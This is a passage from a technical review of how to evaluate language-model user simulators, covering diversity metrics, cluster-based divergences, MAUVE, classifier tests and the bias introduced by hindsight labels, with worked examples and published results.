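Human data support the idea that longer conversations give users more time to express negative emotions. *Controllable User Simulation* also describes an extension of ConvApparel with more assistants. Among shoppers who talked to one very terse assistant, 5.2% had expressed a negative emotion by the first turn and 11.9% by the fourth.

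Sentiment also depends on the assistant. Across 13 assistants that helped people shop for footwear, the share of conversations with negative sentiment ranged from 4.7% to 14.1%. Small differences in complaints on WildChat could therefore arise because the simulations used an imitation of ChatGPT. The difference in pushback may be due to chance. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these shares, and reliably distinguishing 1.8% from 2.1% would take at least 7,500 simulated conversations.

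The loss of playfulness is therefore the best evidence here of a change in the simulated users themselves. Coverage is only partly lost, because playful users still appear, but half as often as they should. Complaints and playfulness both become less common, which is the same pattern that let the muted simulator in the invented example keep its average while losing both extremes. The paper reports the shares of particular tones but no overall sentiment score, so it is unknown whether the average mood on WildChat stayed the same.

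### Varied words and varied users

UserLM has the strongest published result for variety in a fine-tuned simulator: its opening messages shared as few words with one another as those of real users. Naous and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, averaged over all pairs of openings. If A and B are the sets of different words in two messages, the index is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

the number of words they share divided by the number of different words they contain between them. "Help me write a cover letter" and "write me a poem" share three words out of seven, so J is 0.43. The diversity score is 100 × (1 − the average J), so higher means less overlap.

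| Source of opening messages | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | 94.55 |
| USP-8b | 94.37 |
| Humans (PRISM) | 94.01 |
| UserLM-1b | 90.90 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 74.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 66.10 |

USP-8b is a simulator that another team fine-tuned on 94,874 conversations from a different chatbot site. On average, two openings from GPT-4o shared about a quarter of their words, compared with about 6% for people and 5% for UserLM-8b. This is good evidence that fine-tuning removes the stock phrases that prompted models reuse regardless of subject. The smaller UserLM is about three points less varied than people, so a small model may lose some variety even with the same training data.

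This result is much weaker evidence that UserLM simulates as many kinds of people as there really are. Suppose a simulator had only 20 opening messages, with no words in common, and sent each of them 100 times. About 5% of its pairs would be identical and the rest would share nothing, so it would score 95.05, higher than the real users. Averaging over all pairs mostly hides the repetition. Measuring how closely each message resembles its nearest neighbour would reveal it, because every message would have an exact copy.

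The score also rises with things other than style, such as a wider range of subjects or message lengths. A message with 5 different words and one with 50 cannot have a Jaccard index above 0.1, even if the longer message contains every word of the shorter one. The index also ignores meaning, so "shorten this essay" and "make my paper briefer" count as completely different.

Holding the task constant removes the effect of subject matter. When Naous and colleagues ran several simulations of the same coding or mathematics task, the average difference in vocabulary between two runs was 0.71 for UserLM-8b and 0.40 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 1 means no shared words. There is no figure for real people on the same tasks, so 0.71 could be too little variety, too much or about right.

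The results for UserLM are less favorable in later messages. Liu and colleagues joined all the messages from each source into one text and computed a standard measure of lexical diversity, roughly the number of words before repetition becomes common. Real users scored 59.0, UserLM scored 21.4, and the prompted simulators scored between 112 and 153.

UserLM's messages averaged about 12 words in that study, so 21 words cover about two messages. If the messages were joined in order, the low score mostly reflects repetition from one message to the next. That would fit the simulations by Naous and colleagues, in which UserLM repeated information the task required in 54% of conversations, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. UserLM can therefore write varied openings across conversations and still vary too little within one. Its usual output filters may contribute to the repetition.

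By contrast, GPT-4o-mini's openings were the most alike in the test by Naous and colleagues, but with different prompts it scored 112 and 117 on the vocabulary measure that Liu and colleagues used, nearly twice the human figure. A simulator can use a large vocabulary and still make its users sound alike.

### Distances within and between users

Embeddings can capture similarities in meaning that word counts miss. Researchers usually compare two embeddings a and b by their cosine distance,

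d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 0 when they point in the same direction. If every embedding has length 1, this equals half the squared straight-line distance between them, and the division of variance into within-user and between-user parts carries over exactly. Let W be the average distance between two conversations by the same person, and D the average distance between conversations by different people. The variation between users is then

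B = D − W

If real people have D = 0.65 and W = 0.50, then B is 0.15. A simulator with D = 0.60 and W = 0.60 nearly matches the human distance between different users, but its B is zero. Two of its users differ no more than two conversations with the same user do, so it is in effect simulating the same person every time.

Subtracting the average within-user distance from the average between-user distance works only if both averages compare conversations on the same mix of topics. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared each person's conversations across four kinds of topic, but compared different people's conversations within a single kind. Their within-user distances therefore include differences due to topic, and subtracting them would understate how much people differ. Separating the effect of topic from each person's own variation would require several conversations per person on the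 same kind of topic.

Even without the subtraction, the raw distances between users show a large gap between simulated and human pairs. The KS statistic is above 0.90 on every kind of topic, which means there is a distance below which more than 90% of simulated pairs fall, but fewer than 10% of human pairs. The p-values are less informative because the pairs aren't independent. The 530 people make about 140,000 pairs, and each person appears in hundreds of them. The gap was widest for conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people differed most from one another and simulated users stayed close together.

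Much of this lost variety was in subject matter. Participants chose their own subjects, and the simulated users tended to choose debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only the real people raised abortion, immigration to the UK or news from after GPT-4o's training. An embedding combines subject, mood and style, so these distances don't measure how much variety was lost in each. To study style alone, researchers would need to give real and simulated users the same task.

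### Agreeableness in PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues measured style separately by having GPT-5.4 score the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. One was sycophancy, which here means excessive praise of the assistant, unwarranted agreement and seeking its approval.

| Trait | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
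| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Repeating the profile word for word | 1.36 | 3.62 |

These are shifts in the average, and they don't establish that the simulated users were too alike in style. Real users were the more uniform group on sycophancy, since 90% of them got the lowest possible score. A simulator that scored above that minimum could easily have a variance ratio above 1, but the extra variety would be flattery that real users hardly ever offer.

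Simulated users' scores started at the wrong level and also changed differently from real users' scores during a conversation. Their sycophancy rose sharply as soon as they had an answer to respond to and kept rising, while real users' sycophancy rose only slightly. When an assistant acted more like a friend, real users tended to do the same in their next message. Simulated users did not, and their friendliness depended mainly on how friendly they had already been.

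All of these simulated users were prompted rather than fine-tuned. The fine-tuning in the study's full title refers to the assistants, two of which Kirk and colleagues trained on people's preferences. Kirk and colleagues call their way of simulating users "relatively naive". Their results don't show whether a fine-tuned simulator would be as uniform or as eager to please, and the comparison of opening messages suggests it could behave quite differently.

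Repeating the experiment with a fine-tuned simulator would settle the question. UserLM is a reasonable candidate, but researchers would first need a way to make it play the same person in all sixteen of a participant's conversations, one with each of the four assistants on each kind of topic.

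## Comparing whole conversations with clusters and classifiers

A simulator can match human users on length, dialogue acts, mood and style separately but combine them differently. Suppose half of real users are terse, half are annoyed, and most of the annoyed users are terse. A simulator could get both proportions right but make its annoyed users chatty, and testing one measure at a time would not reveal the error. Comparing whole conversations can reveal it, either by sorting them into types and comparing how common each type is among real and simulated users, or by training a classifier to tell real and simulated conversations apart.

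### Sorting conversations into types

Mehri and colleagues developed a detailed version of the sorting approach. It has four steps:

1. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation under six headings: how the user makes requests, how they respond to the assistant, what background they give, their style, and two standard schemes for labelling dialogue acts.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of 1,024 numbers.
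3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the real and simulated descriptions together into 500 clusters of similar ones.
4. The share of real conversations in each cluster is compared with the share of simulated ones.

The comparison used 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, plus one simulated conversation for each real one. The clusters contain an average of 20 conversations each.

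The descriptions must not mention the conversation's subject. Each simulator receives a real user's goal, so clusters based on subject would match almost automatically. When Mehri and colleagues embedded the conversations themselves instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to people. They attribute this to overlap in wording and meaning, which is plausible, but the result also means that the measured gap between simulators and people depends on what the describing model includes.

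### What forward and backward divergence show

Write P(c) for the share of human conversations in cluster c and Q(c) for the simulator's share. The forward KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), is the same measure that SFT minimises, applied to clusters instead of messages. Each cluster contributes P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)]. The backward divergence, KL(Q‖P), swaps the two distributions. Here is an invented example with four clusters:

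| Type of user | Human share | Simulated share | Contribution to forward KL | Contribution to backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one request | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Refines the request | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Corrects the assistant | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| Complains | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Forward KL is larger because the simulator has nearly lost two types of behaviour that make up 30% of human conversations. If the human and simulated columns were swapped, forward KL would be 0.26 and backward KL 0.38, which would indicate a simulator that produces too much of what people rarely do.

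Coverage and precision can also be computed from clusters. If a simulator produced only the first two types, in shares of 0.75 and 0.25, it would cover 70% of human behaviour with a precision of 100%. Its forward KL would be infinite because it would never produce the other two types. Researchers avoid this by adding a small amount to every cluster, called smoothing, but the result then depends on how much they add.

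Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It ranges from 0 to 0.69 with natural logarithms, and it is 0.07 in the example. Swapping the columns doesn't change it, so it measures the size of a mismatch but not its direction.

None of these divergences depends on how similar the clusters are. If every simulated user were slightly politer than a human counterpart, many conversations would move to a neighbouring cluster, and both KL divergences could be large without any loss of spread. The effective number of clusters measures spread more directly. It is e raised to the power of the entropy, with the entropy calculated using natural logarithms. In the example, it is 3.6 for people and 2.2 for the simulator.

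### Results for 24 simulators

Mehri and colleagues tested 22 prompted general models and two trained simulators, UserLM-8b and HumanLM, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning. These are some of the results, where lower is closer to people:

| Simulator | Coding: forward KL | Coding: backward KL | Coding: JS | Writing: forward KL | Writing: backward KL | Writing: JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
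| Second set of real users | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.246 | 0.482 | 0.471 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.247 | 0.514 | 0.519 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.248 | 0.482 | 0.489 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.349 | 0.392 | 0.424 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.584 | 0.591 | 0.608 | 0.630 | 0.642 | 0.660 |

The human-to-human difference is about what chance alone would produce. For two samples of n conversations from the same population, with k equally common clusters, the expected JS divergence is about (k − 1)/(4n), which is 0.025 here. The simulators' gaps are far larger than sampling noise would explain, although the change of assistant may account for part of them.

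UserLM-8b ranked seventh of the 24 simulators on coding and first on writing by JS divergence, but its training data overlap with the test conversations. General models newer than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have appeared, so the ranking of prompted simulators is out of date.

On coding, UserLM-8b's backward KL is higher than its forward KL, by a wider margin than for any other simulator. Taken at face value, this means that producing behaviour people rarely show was at least as large a fault as missing behaviour they do show, which would be evidence against explaining the simulator's errors by collapse alone.

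However, the order of the two figures is weak evidence. JS divergence can't exceed a quarter of the sum of forward and backward KL. For UserLM-8b on coding, that limit is 0.179, but the reported JS divergence is 0.349. The formulas above therefore can't produce all three figures from the same cluster shares, even if some figures use a different logarithm base. Heavy smoothing or computing each KL against the average distribution M could explain the discrepancy, and either could hide which fault is larger. In the four-cluster example, KL against M is 0.06 for the human distribution and 0.08 for the simulated one, which reverses the true order.

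The results for separate aspects of behaviour show that fine-tuning brought UserLM-8b closer to human users than the other simulators in how it writes, but not in how it responds to the assistant. On communication style in coding conversations, UserLM-8b had the lowest JS divergence, at 0.356. GPT-5.4 came next with 0.417, and 17 of the 24 simulators scored above 0.6. On how users respond to the assistant, UserLM-8b scored 0.408, and 15 simulators did better.

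Mehri and colleagues also measured how closely each real user's behaviour resembles that of the nearest simulated user. For style in coding conversations, the average similarity was 0.906 with UserLM-8b and 0.924 when a second set of real users replaced the simulated ones. This measures only coverage, so a simulator could score well by producing each kind of user once and then repeating one of them thousands of times.

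### Which behaviours are missing

Clusters have an advantage over a single score because researchers can look inside them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro simulating users in coding conversations, Mehri and colleagues searched for terms distinctive of clusters dominated by real users, clusters dominated by simulated users, and balanced clusters. The simulator was good at asking for alternatives, rejecting solutions and pointing out errors. It lost coverage of terse, businesslike and authoritative users, and it shifted towards politeness, with too much friendliness, thanks and formal greeting.

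The prompted simulators also resembled one another. Of all pairwise comparisons among the 24 simulators on both tasks, 30% had a JS divergence below 0.10. Switching from one general model to another may therefore add little variety. UserLM-8b differed most from the others, with an average divergence of 0.41, so it is a natural candidate for mixing with a general model.

Clusters of whole conversations can miss errors in the order of events. Kang and colleagues checked order directly, using human conversations about travel and restaurant bookings and replacing one user message at a time with a simulated one. They then compared sequences of dialogue acts. For single acts, the divergence from people was 0.184 for the post-trained Qwen3-14B and 0.180 for its base version. For sequences of three turns, it was 0.389 and 0.331. The post-trained model used each act about as often as the base model,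 but was worse at choosing the right moment. (These figures are square roots of the JS divergence, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above.)

### How reliable the clusters are

Mehri and colleagues gave 15 people 25 sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This shows that the clusters group similar descriptions, but not that the descriptions are accurate. Qwen3.5-122B wrote the descriptions, played the assistant in the simulated conversations, and was one of the simulators under test.

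The ranking of simulators changed little when the researchers used another clustering algorithm or anywhere from 50 to 2,000 clusters, with rank correlations of at least 0.94. It was somewhat more sensitive to the embedding model, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. A stable ranking helps in choosing a simulator, but it doesn't show whether the simulator's behaviour is too narrow.

The researchers also trained a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a single flat boundary, to distinguish real from simulated descriptions. Its accuracy was between 91% and 99.6%, depending on the simulator. If simulated users behaved like people on average but varied less, a flat boundary could do little better than guess, because both groups would be centred on the same point. The high accuracy therefore shows that the typical simulated user differs from the typical human. The spread may also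 be wrong, but lost variety around the human average can't be the main reason for the gap.

### MAUVE

MAUVE is another score based on clusters, which its developers designed for comparing human and machine-written text. It uses a range of weighted averages of the human and simulated distributions:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

For each weight λ between 0 and 1, it plots a point with the coordinates

(exp[−c KL(Q‖R)], exp[−c KL(P‖R)])

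where c is a scaling constant. Low precision reduces the horizontal coordinate and low coverage reduces the vertical one. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve, from nearly 0 for distributions that don't overlap to 1 for identical ones.

MAUVE is about 0.8 for the four-cluster example with c = 5. Swapping the human and simulated shares reflects the curve but leaves the area under it unchanged. MAUVE penalises both missing and surplus behaviour, but you can't tell from a low score which is present.

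Kang and colleagues applied MAUVE to single messages rather than whole conversations. For 1,024 WildChat histories, they compared the models' next messages with the ones people had sent. The last column repeats the Vendi scores, which measure variety among replies to the same history.

| Model | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, post-trained | Vendi score, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 0.966 | 0.623 | 5.5 |
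| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.861 | 0.781 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.969 | 0.501 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.968 | 0.874 | 3.3 |

Post-training lowered the score of every model in the table, which supports the view that assistants are a poor starting point for simulators. The larger base models score about as high as sampling noise is likely to allow. Mehri and colleagues, using a different set-up, compared two sets of real users on separate aspects of behaviour and got MAUVE scores between 0.92 and 0.97.

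On the booking conversations, however, the base models' scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.71, and the post-trained Qwen2.5 models scored slightly higher than their base versions.

The post-trained Qwen3-14B has the highest MAUVE of the four post-trained models, but its replies to any one history vary the least. This is possible because MAUVE used only one message per history, and the histories were all different. A simulator that always gave the same reply to a given history could score close to 1 if its replies across all histories were distributed like human replies. MAUVE therefore can't detect a lack of variety in replies to the same history, which matters to a developer who runs one task a hundred times to simulate a hundred different users.

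None of these models had been fine-tuned on user messages, so the scores don't show what fine-tuning does to variety.

### Training a classifier to spot the simulator

A classifier two-sample test checks whether a classifier can tell human conversations from simulated ones, without needing a list of behaviours to compare. Researchers train the classifier on some of the conversations and measure its accuracy on the rest. If there are equal numbers of each kind, 50% accuracy means the classifier does no better than guessing.

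The best possible classifier would assign each conversation to whichever source produces it more often. Its accuracy is

½ + ½ TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. In the four-cluster example TV is 0.30, so a classifier that saw only the type of user could be right at most 65% of the time. A real classifier may miss some differences, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on the true distance.

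Meshi and colleagues built such a classifier from all 4,146 human conversations in ConvApparel and 3,549 from their prompted, example-retrieving and fine-tuned simulators, holding out a fifth for testing. The language model they used as the classifier was right 57% of the time before training, barely better than always answering "human", and 99% of the time after. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and pairs of words reached 92%, so vocabulary alone was enough to identify most simulated conversations.

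The researchers also used the trained classifier to score how human each conversation seemed, from 0 to 1. The simulated conversations averaged 0.004. By this measure, the fine-tuned simulator looks no better than the prompted one, even though it was closer to people on most measures of length and dialogue acts.

A classifier trained to spot the prompted simulator recognised only 4% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as simulated, while one trained on the fine-tuned simulator recognised 96% of the prompted simulator's conversations. Fine-tuning had removed the obvious signs of a prompted model but left others that a classifier had to learn separately. A developer therefore needs to retrain the classifier for every new simulator, because an old one may miss simulated conversations that a retrained one would easily detect.

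### Why easy detection does not prove collapse

High classifier accuracy shows that simulated and human conversations differ consistently, but not that the simulator has lost variety. For example, a simulator could reproduce the full range of human messages but end each one with two spaces, and a classifier could then identify it every time.

*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026) shows this with real models. The researchers fine-tuned six small language models, with at most about a billion parameters each, on 87,677 technical-support chats between a telecoms company's customers and its human agents. Each model learned to play both the customer and the agent from short role descriptions, then generated whole conversations by talking to itself. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model. They measured diversity as the number of different word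 sequences divided by the total number of sequences.

| Source | Classifier accuracy, whole conversations | Diversity, whole conversations | Classifier accuracy, single customer messages | Diversity, single customer messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 0.67 | – | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.977 | 0.65 | 0.779 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.986 | 0.62 | 0.636 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.998 | 0.40 | 0.800 | 0.80 |
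| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 0.994 | 0.26 | 0.860 | 0.69 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.998 | 0.24 | 0.880 | 0.63 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.998 | 0.14 | 0.889 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 1.000 | 0.63 | 0.929 | 0.74 |

Near-perfect classifier accuracy on whole conversations does not show whether a model lacks variety. The classifier was at least 97.7% accurate on every model, while diversity ranged from nearly human to about a fifth of the human level. Accuracy was the same for Llama and the smallest SmolLM2, although Llama's diversity was almost three times as high. GPT-4o-mini was the easiest to detect, even though its diversity was close to that of people.

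The diversity ratio also falls when a simulated customer repeats phrases within a conversation, so a low value does not necessarily mean that the customers resemble one another.

The classifier was less accurate on single customer messages, which the models wrote in reply to real conversation histories, but its accuracy there was more informative. Across the fine-tuned models, it was more accurate when the messages were less diverse, though with only six models this may not hold generally. It misclassified Gemma's messages as human most often, but they were slightly more diverse than human ones.

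The results of the two tests differ partly because a whole conversation contains more text than a single message. The conversations averaged 20 turns, about ten of them by the customer. If a classifier is right about 64% of the time on a single message, a majority vote over nine independent messages is right about 80% of the time. Slight differences in each message can therefore make a whole conversation easy to recognise. The agent was also simulated in the whole conversations, so the classifier could have detected an unrealistic agent rather than an unrealistic customer.

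The results for the two Qwen models don't fit the advice to start from a base model. The fine-tuned base version was much less diverse than the instruction-tuned one (0.26 compared with 0.65), the opposite of what Naous and colleagues found for opening messages with UserLM. This is only one pair of models, both much smaller than UserLM, but the better starting point may depend on the model and on what researchers measure.

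### Collapse that is hard to detect

Suppose 10% of real users complain, and simulated users never do but otherwise behave exactly like real ones. The total variation distance is then 0.1, so even the best possible classifier would be right only 55% of the time. A developer might take that as near-proof that the simulator is realistic, even though it leaves out every user who complains.

Kang and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on both human and simulated conversations will easily detect a lack of diversity. This holds for severe collapse, but a classifier that sees one conversation at a time is poor at detecting that a rare behaviour is missing. Showing it groups of conversations would help. A group of 20 human conversations contains at least one complaint 88% of the time, and a simulated group never does. A classifier that labels a group human whenever it contains a complaint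 would therefore be right 94% of the time.

Human judges have the same difficulty. Veyret and colleagues asked 16 volunteers to choose the more realistic of two conversations and collected 333 votes. On the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, real conversations scored 1,111, the instruction-tuned Qwen model 1,103 and GPT-4o-mini 845. The volunteers could barely tell Qwen from real customers, but a classifier could do so 97.7% of the time. Kang and colleagues point out that a simulator could win such comparisons by always giving the most typical human reply, which would be an extreme case of diversity collapse.

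Two-dimensional plots of embeddings can also mislead, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can hide the differences that a classifier uses. When Veyret and colleagues plotted the classifier's embeddings this way, the Qwen conversations looked indistinguishable from real ones.

### Comparing eight kinds of behaviour

A classifier's accuracy gives a developer little idea of what to fix. Liu and colleagues designed a framework called realsim that compares real and simulated users on eight dimensions. Two are users' intent in each message and the feedback they give. Three are the emotion, personal information and knowledge of the subject that they reveal. The other three are length, language and errors in the writing.

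The researchers applied it to 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, from nutrition to song-writing, and to seven simulators. They used total variation distance for labels such as intent and the Wasserstein distance for counts. The Wasserstein distance is the average gap between matching quantiles of the two distributions. The table compares UserLM-8b with the closest and furthest of the six prompted simulators on each measure.

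| Measure | UserLM-8b | Closest prompted | Furthest prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent (%) | 9.9 | 14.7 | 29.6 |
| Feedback (%) | 6.7 | 25.4 | 45.4 |
| Emotion (%) | 3.0 | 2.1 | 18.8 |
| Personal information (%) | 22.7 | 49.6 | 91.5 |
| Turns | 1.52 | 0.70 | 2.69 |
| Words per conversation | 60.4 | 208.8 | 1,951.3 |
| Writing errors | 1.87 | 3.05 | 7.33 |

UserLM-8b was closest to people on everything except emotion and turns. This is good evidence that fine-tuning makes the mix of behaviour more realistic, despite the possible overlap with its training data.

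The Wasserstein distance is more informative alongside the difference in means. It is always at least as large as that difference, and the two are equal when one distribution lies at or below the other at every quantile. UserLM-8b wrote 60 fewer words per conversation than real users on average, and its Wasserstein distance was 60.4, so its conversations were shorter across almost the whole range, as expected from the 25-word limit on its messages.

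The mean number of turns differed by only 0.42, but the distance between the distributions was 1.52. With both sets ranked by length, the simulated conversations must have been longer than the real ones at some ranks and shorter at others, so the distributions had different shapes. A simulated distribution that was either too narrow or too wide could produce these figures. The rules that kept simulated conversations between four and ten turns may have contributed to the mismatch.

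Realsim also tests whether simulated users' behaviour varies by subject as real users' behaviour does. For each behaviour, it correlates the human and simulated rates across the 16 domains. UserLM-8b had a correlation of 0.92 for intent but only 0.47 for emotion, compared with about 0.7 for the two GPT-5.2 simulators. UserLM-8b expressed nearly the right mix of emotions overall, but not in the right conversations. For example, real users expressed more sadness when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, and UserLM-8b did not reproduce this. These correlations are rough estimates because there are only 16 domains, with 50 to 95 real conversations in each.

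### Choosing a test

The choice of test depends on what the developer wants to know, and several of these tests cannot identify diversity collapse at all.

| Question | Suitable test | What would indicate diversity collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Can anything distinguish simulated users from real ones? | Classifier | Nothing, because any consistent difference raises accuracy |
| Which of several simulators is closest to people overall? | JS divergence or MAUVE | Nothing, because both ignore the direction of the error |
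| Is missing behaviour a bigger problem than surplus behaviour? | Forward and backward KL | Forward KL well above backward KL, with fewer effective clusters |
| Which kinds of user are missing? | Cluster shares, read alongside the conversations | Several common human clusters that are nearly empty |
| Do lengths vary enough? | Variance ratio and percentiles | A ratio below 1, with both extremes missing |
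| Does the same task produce different users? | Repeated runs of each task | Less variation between runs than between people given that task |
| Do users behave differently in different domains? | Realsim's correlations, plus the spread of rates across domains | Rates that change less between domains than human rates do |

A developer looking for collapse should start with the variance ratio and the cluster shares, then use a classifier to search for differences those tests missed. A classifier's human-to-human baseline is its accuracy at separating two groups of real users. If that baseline is 60%, then 60% accuracy at separating simulated users from real ones is no evidence against the simulator.

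## Distortion from labels written after the conversation ended

Developers can't ask a simulator trained with unlabelled SFT for a particular kind of user. A team testing how well an assistant calms people down needs hundreds of frustrated customers, but such a simulator produces only a few by chance. The common solution is a hindsight label, a description of the user or the outcome, such as "ends frustrated", that a language model writes after reading the finished conversation. SFT then trains the simulator to write every message, including the first, with that label in its prompt. At test time, developers choose the labels.

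If a label written after the conversation describes the user as frustrated, the cause may have been a bad assistant. The label then contains information about the assistant as well as the user, and the simulator uses that information even in conversations with a different assistant.

### How researchers write the labels

USP, the simulator whose opening messages were about as varied as UserLM's, is a clear example. In *Know You First and Be You Better*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o extract a profile from each complete conversation, covering details such as the user's age, occupation, goals, personality and language style. USP received this profile from the first turn. In a further stage of training, they rewarded USP when a profile extracted from its own conversations resembled the one it had received, which discourages a simulated user from behaving differently with a better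 assistant.

Labels help a simulator reproduce recorded conversations. When USP was given the real conversation history, it wrote next messages that scored 53.4 for similarity in meaning to the real ones, compared with 39.4 for a simulator fine-tuned on the same data without profiles. But each profile came from the conversation that contained the message USP had to predict, so some improvement was to be expected.

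Other methods fit the label even more closely to the original conversation. *MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly simulates a conversation from a draft profile, compares the result with the real one and revises the profile. In these simulations, the assistant model sees the original conversation and follows the original assistant's strategy, so the revisions fit the profile to one user's behaviour with one assistant. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) revises its descriptions in a similar way, and ten rounds raised a judge's fidelity score from 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10. It also separates the task from the user's lasting behaviour so that developers can give the same user a new task, but one conversation can't show which behaviour is lasting. A user who double-checks everything may have started doing so after the assistant's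 first mistake.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) prompts its simulators instead of training them, but one of its labels shows the problem. For mathematics tutoring, GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and rates the student's understanding of each concept, with levels such as "knows well" and "struggling". A good tutor can help a struggling student learn a concept well during the conversation, so the rating partly measures the quality of the tutoring.

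For UserLM-2.0, a successor to UserLM, Gul and colleagues showed the labelling model only the user's messages, to keep the assistant's replies from influencing the label. The replies can still influence it indirectly, because users react to what they read. A message such as "that's still wrong" reveals that the assistant made a mistake. Gul and colleagues also deliberately kept the labels sparse, and a label that gives only a broad goal can carry less information about the assistant.

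### Bias from looking ahead

*Controllable User Simulation* derives the consequences in two theorems and illustrates one with a shopping example. A shopper makes a vague request and the assistant recommends one of two products. Shoppers buy the better product 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. The assistant in the training data recommended each product half the time, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. The hindsight label is "purchase" or "no purchase".

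A simulator trained on these conversations learns to buy whenever the label is "purchase" and to leave whenever it isn't, whatever the assistant recommends. If developers then use the two labels in their original proportions, they get these results:

| Assistant under test | Real purchase rate | Simulated purchase rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends each product half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Always recommends the better product | 80% | 50% |
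| Always recommends the worse product | 20% | 50% |

The average is wrong for both new assistants, and the difference between them has disappeared. But the purchase rate with the original assistant is exactly right, so a check that used only that assistant would miss both errors.

The general result compares how often the simulator and real users would produce a given conversation τ with the same assistant. Write hₜ₋₁ for the conversation before turn t, uₜ for the user's message, aₜ for the assistant's reply and z for the label. P_b is a probability under the assistant that produced the training data. Then

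P_sim(τ) / P(τ) = E[ ∏ₜ P_b(z | hₜ₋₁, uₜ) / P_b(z | hₜ₋₁, uₜ, aₜ) ]

where the expectation runs over the labels that the conversation might receive. Each fraction compares the probability of the label before and after one of the assistant's replies. If the replies never change that probability, every fraction is 1 and the simulated conversations have the right distribution. In the example, a purchase after the better recommendation has a ratio of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, so it is too rare. A refusal after the same recommendation has a ratio of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, so it is far too common.

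The theorem assumes the simulator has learned its training data perfectly, so a larger model or more conversations with the same assistant would not remove the bias.

Researchers in reinforcement learning met the same problem earlier, when they trained models to choose the actions that preceded high scores in recorded data. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a simple gambling game to show that such a model can fail even with infinite data, because some recorded gamblers won by chance and the model copies their bets. For a simulated user, the assistant's reply is the element of chance. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that imitating successful examples does improve decisions, if cautiously, when the definition of success matches the goal of the evaluation. That defence doesn't apply to user simulation, because the aim is to make the same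 decisions as people rather than better ones.

### One label, two assistants

The other theorem covers the case where developers keep the label the same but change the assistant. Suppose users make two kinds of request, A and B, equally often. The original assistant satisfied every A and half of the Bs, so two thirds of its successful conversations began with A. A stricter assistant satisfies half of the As and a tenth of the Bs, so five sixths of its successful conversations begin with A. A simulator given the label "success" still opens with A two thirds of the time.

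To correct this, developers would have to count each simulated A conversation 1.25 times and each B conversation 0.5 times. These weights average 1 and have a variance of 0.125. In general, the weight for the user's message at turn t is

ρₜ = P_e(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, z) / P_sim(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, z)

where P_e is the probability with the new assistant. The weight for a whole conversation, W_T, is the product of its T turn weights. If Vₜ is the variance of ρₜ given the conversation so far, the theorem is that

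Var(W_T) = Σₜ E[W²ₜ₋₁ Vₜ]

and if Vₜ is at least η at every turn, then

Var(W_T) ≥ (1 + η)^T − 1

With η = 0.125, the variance of the weights is at least 0.80 after five turns and 2.25 after ten. When the variance is high, a few simulated conversations would carry much of the total weight, and results averaged over the conversations would be unreliable.

*Controllable User Simulation* calls this growth in the variance of the correction weights "controllability collapse". It is different from diversity collapse, which is a loss of variety in the users' behaviour. In the example, the simulated mix of requests is more even than the real one (2 to 1 instead of 5 to 1), so the simulated users vary too much. If the strict assistant produced the training data and the lenient one is under test, the simulated mix is 5 to 1 when it should be 2 to 1. The simulated users then vary too little, yet the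 variance of the weights is even higher, at 0.2. The theorem predicts that the mismatch will grow, but not whether the simulated users will vary too much or too little.

The growth in variance is also less certain than the paper suggests, because Vₜ can be zero even after a change of assistant, which the paper rules out. If the new assistant satisfied half of the As and a quarter of the Bs, two thirds of successes would still begin with A, so every weight at that turn would be 1 and Vₜ would be zero. The variance is guaranteed to explode only if the mismatch recurs at every turn.

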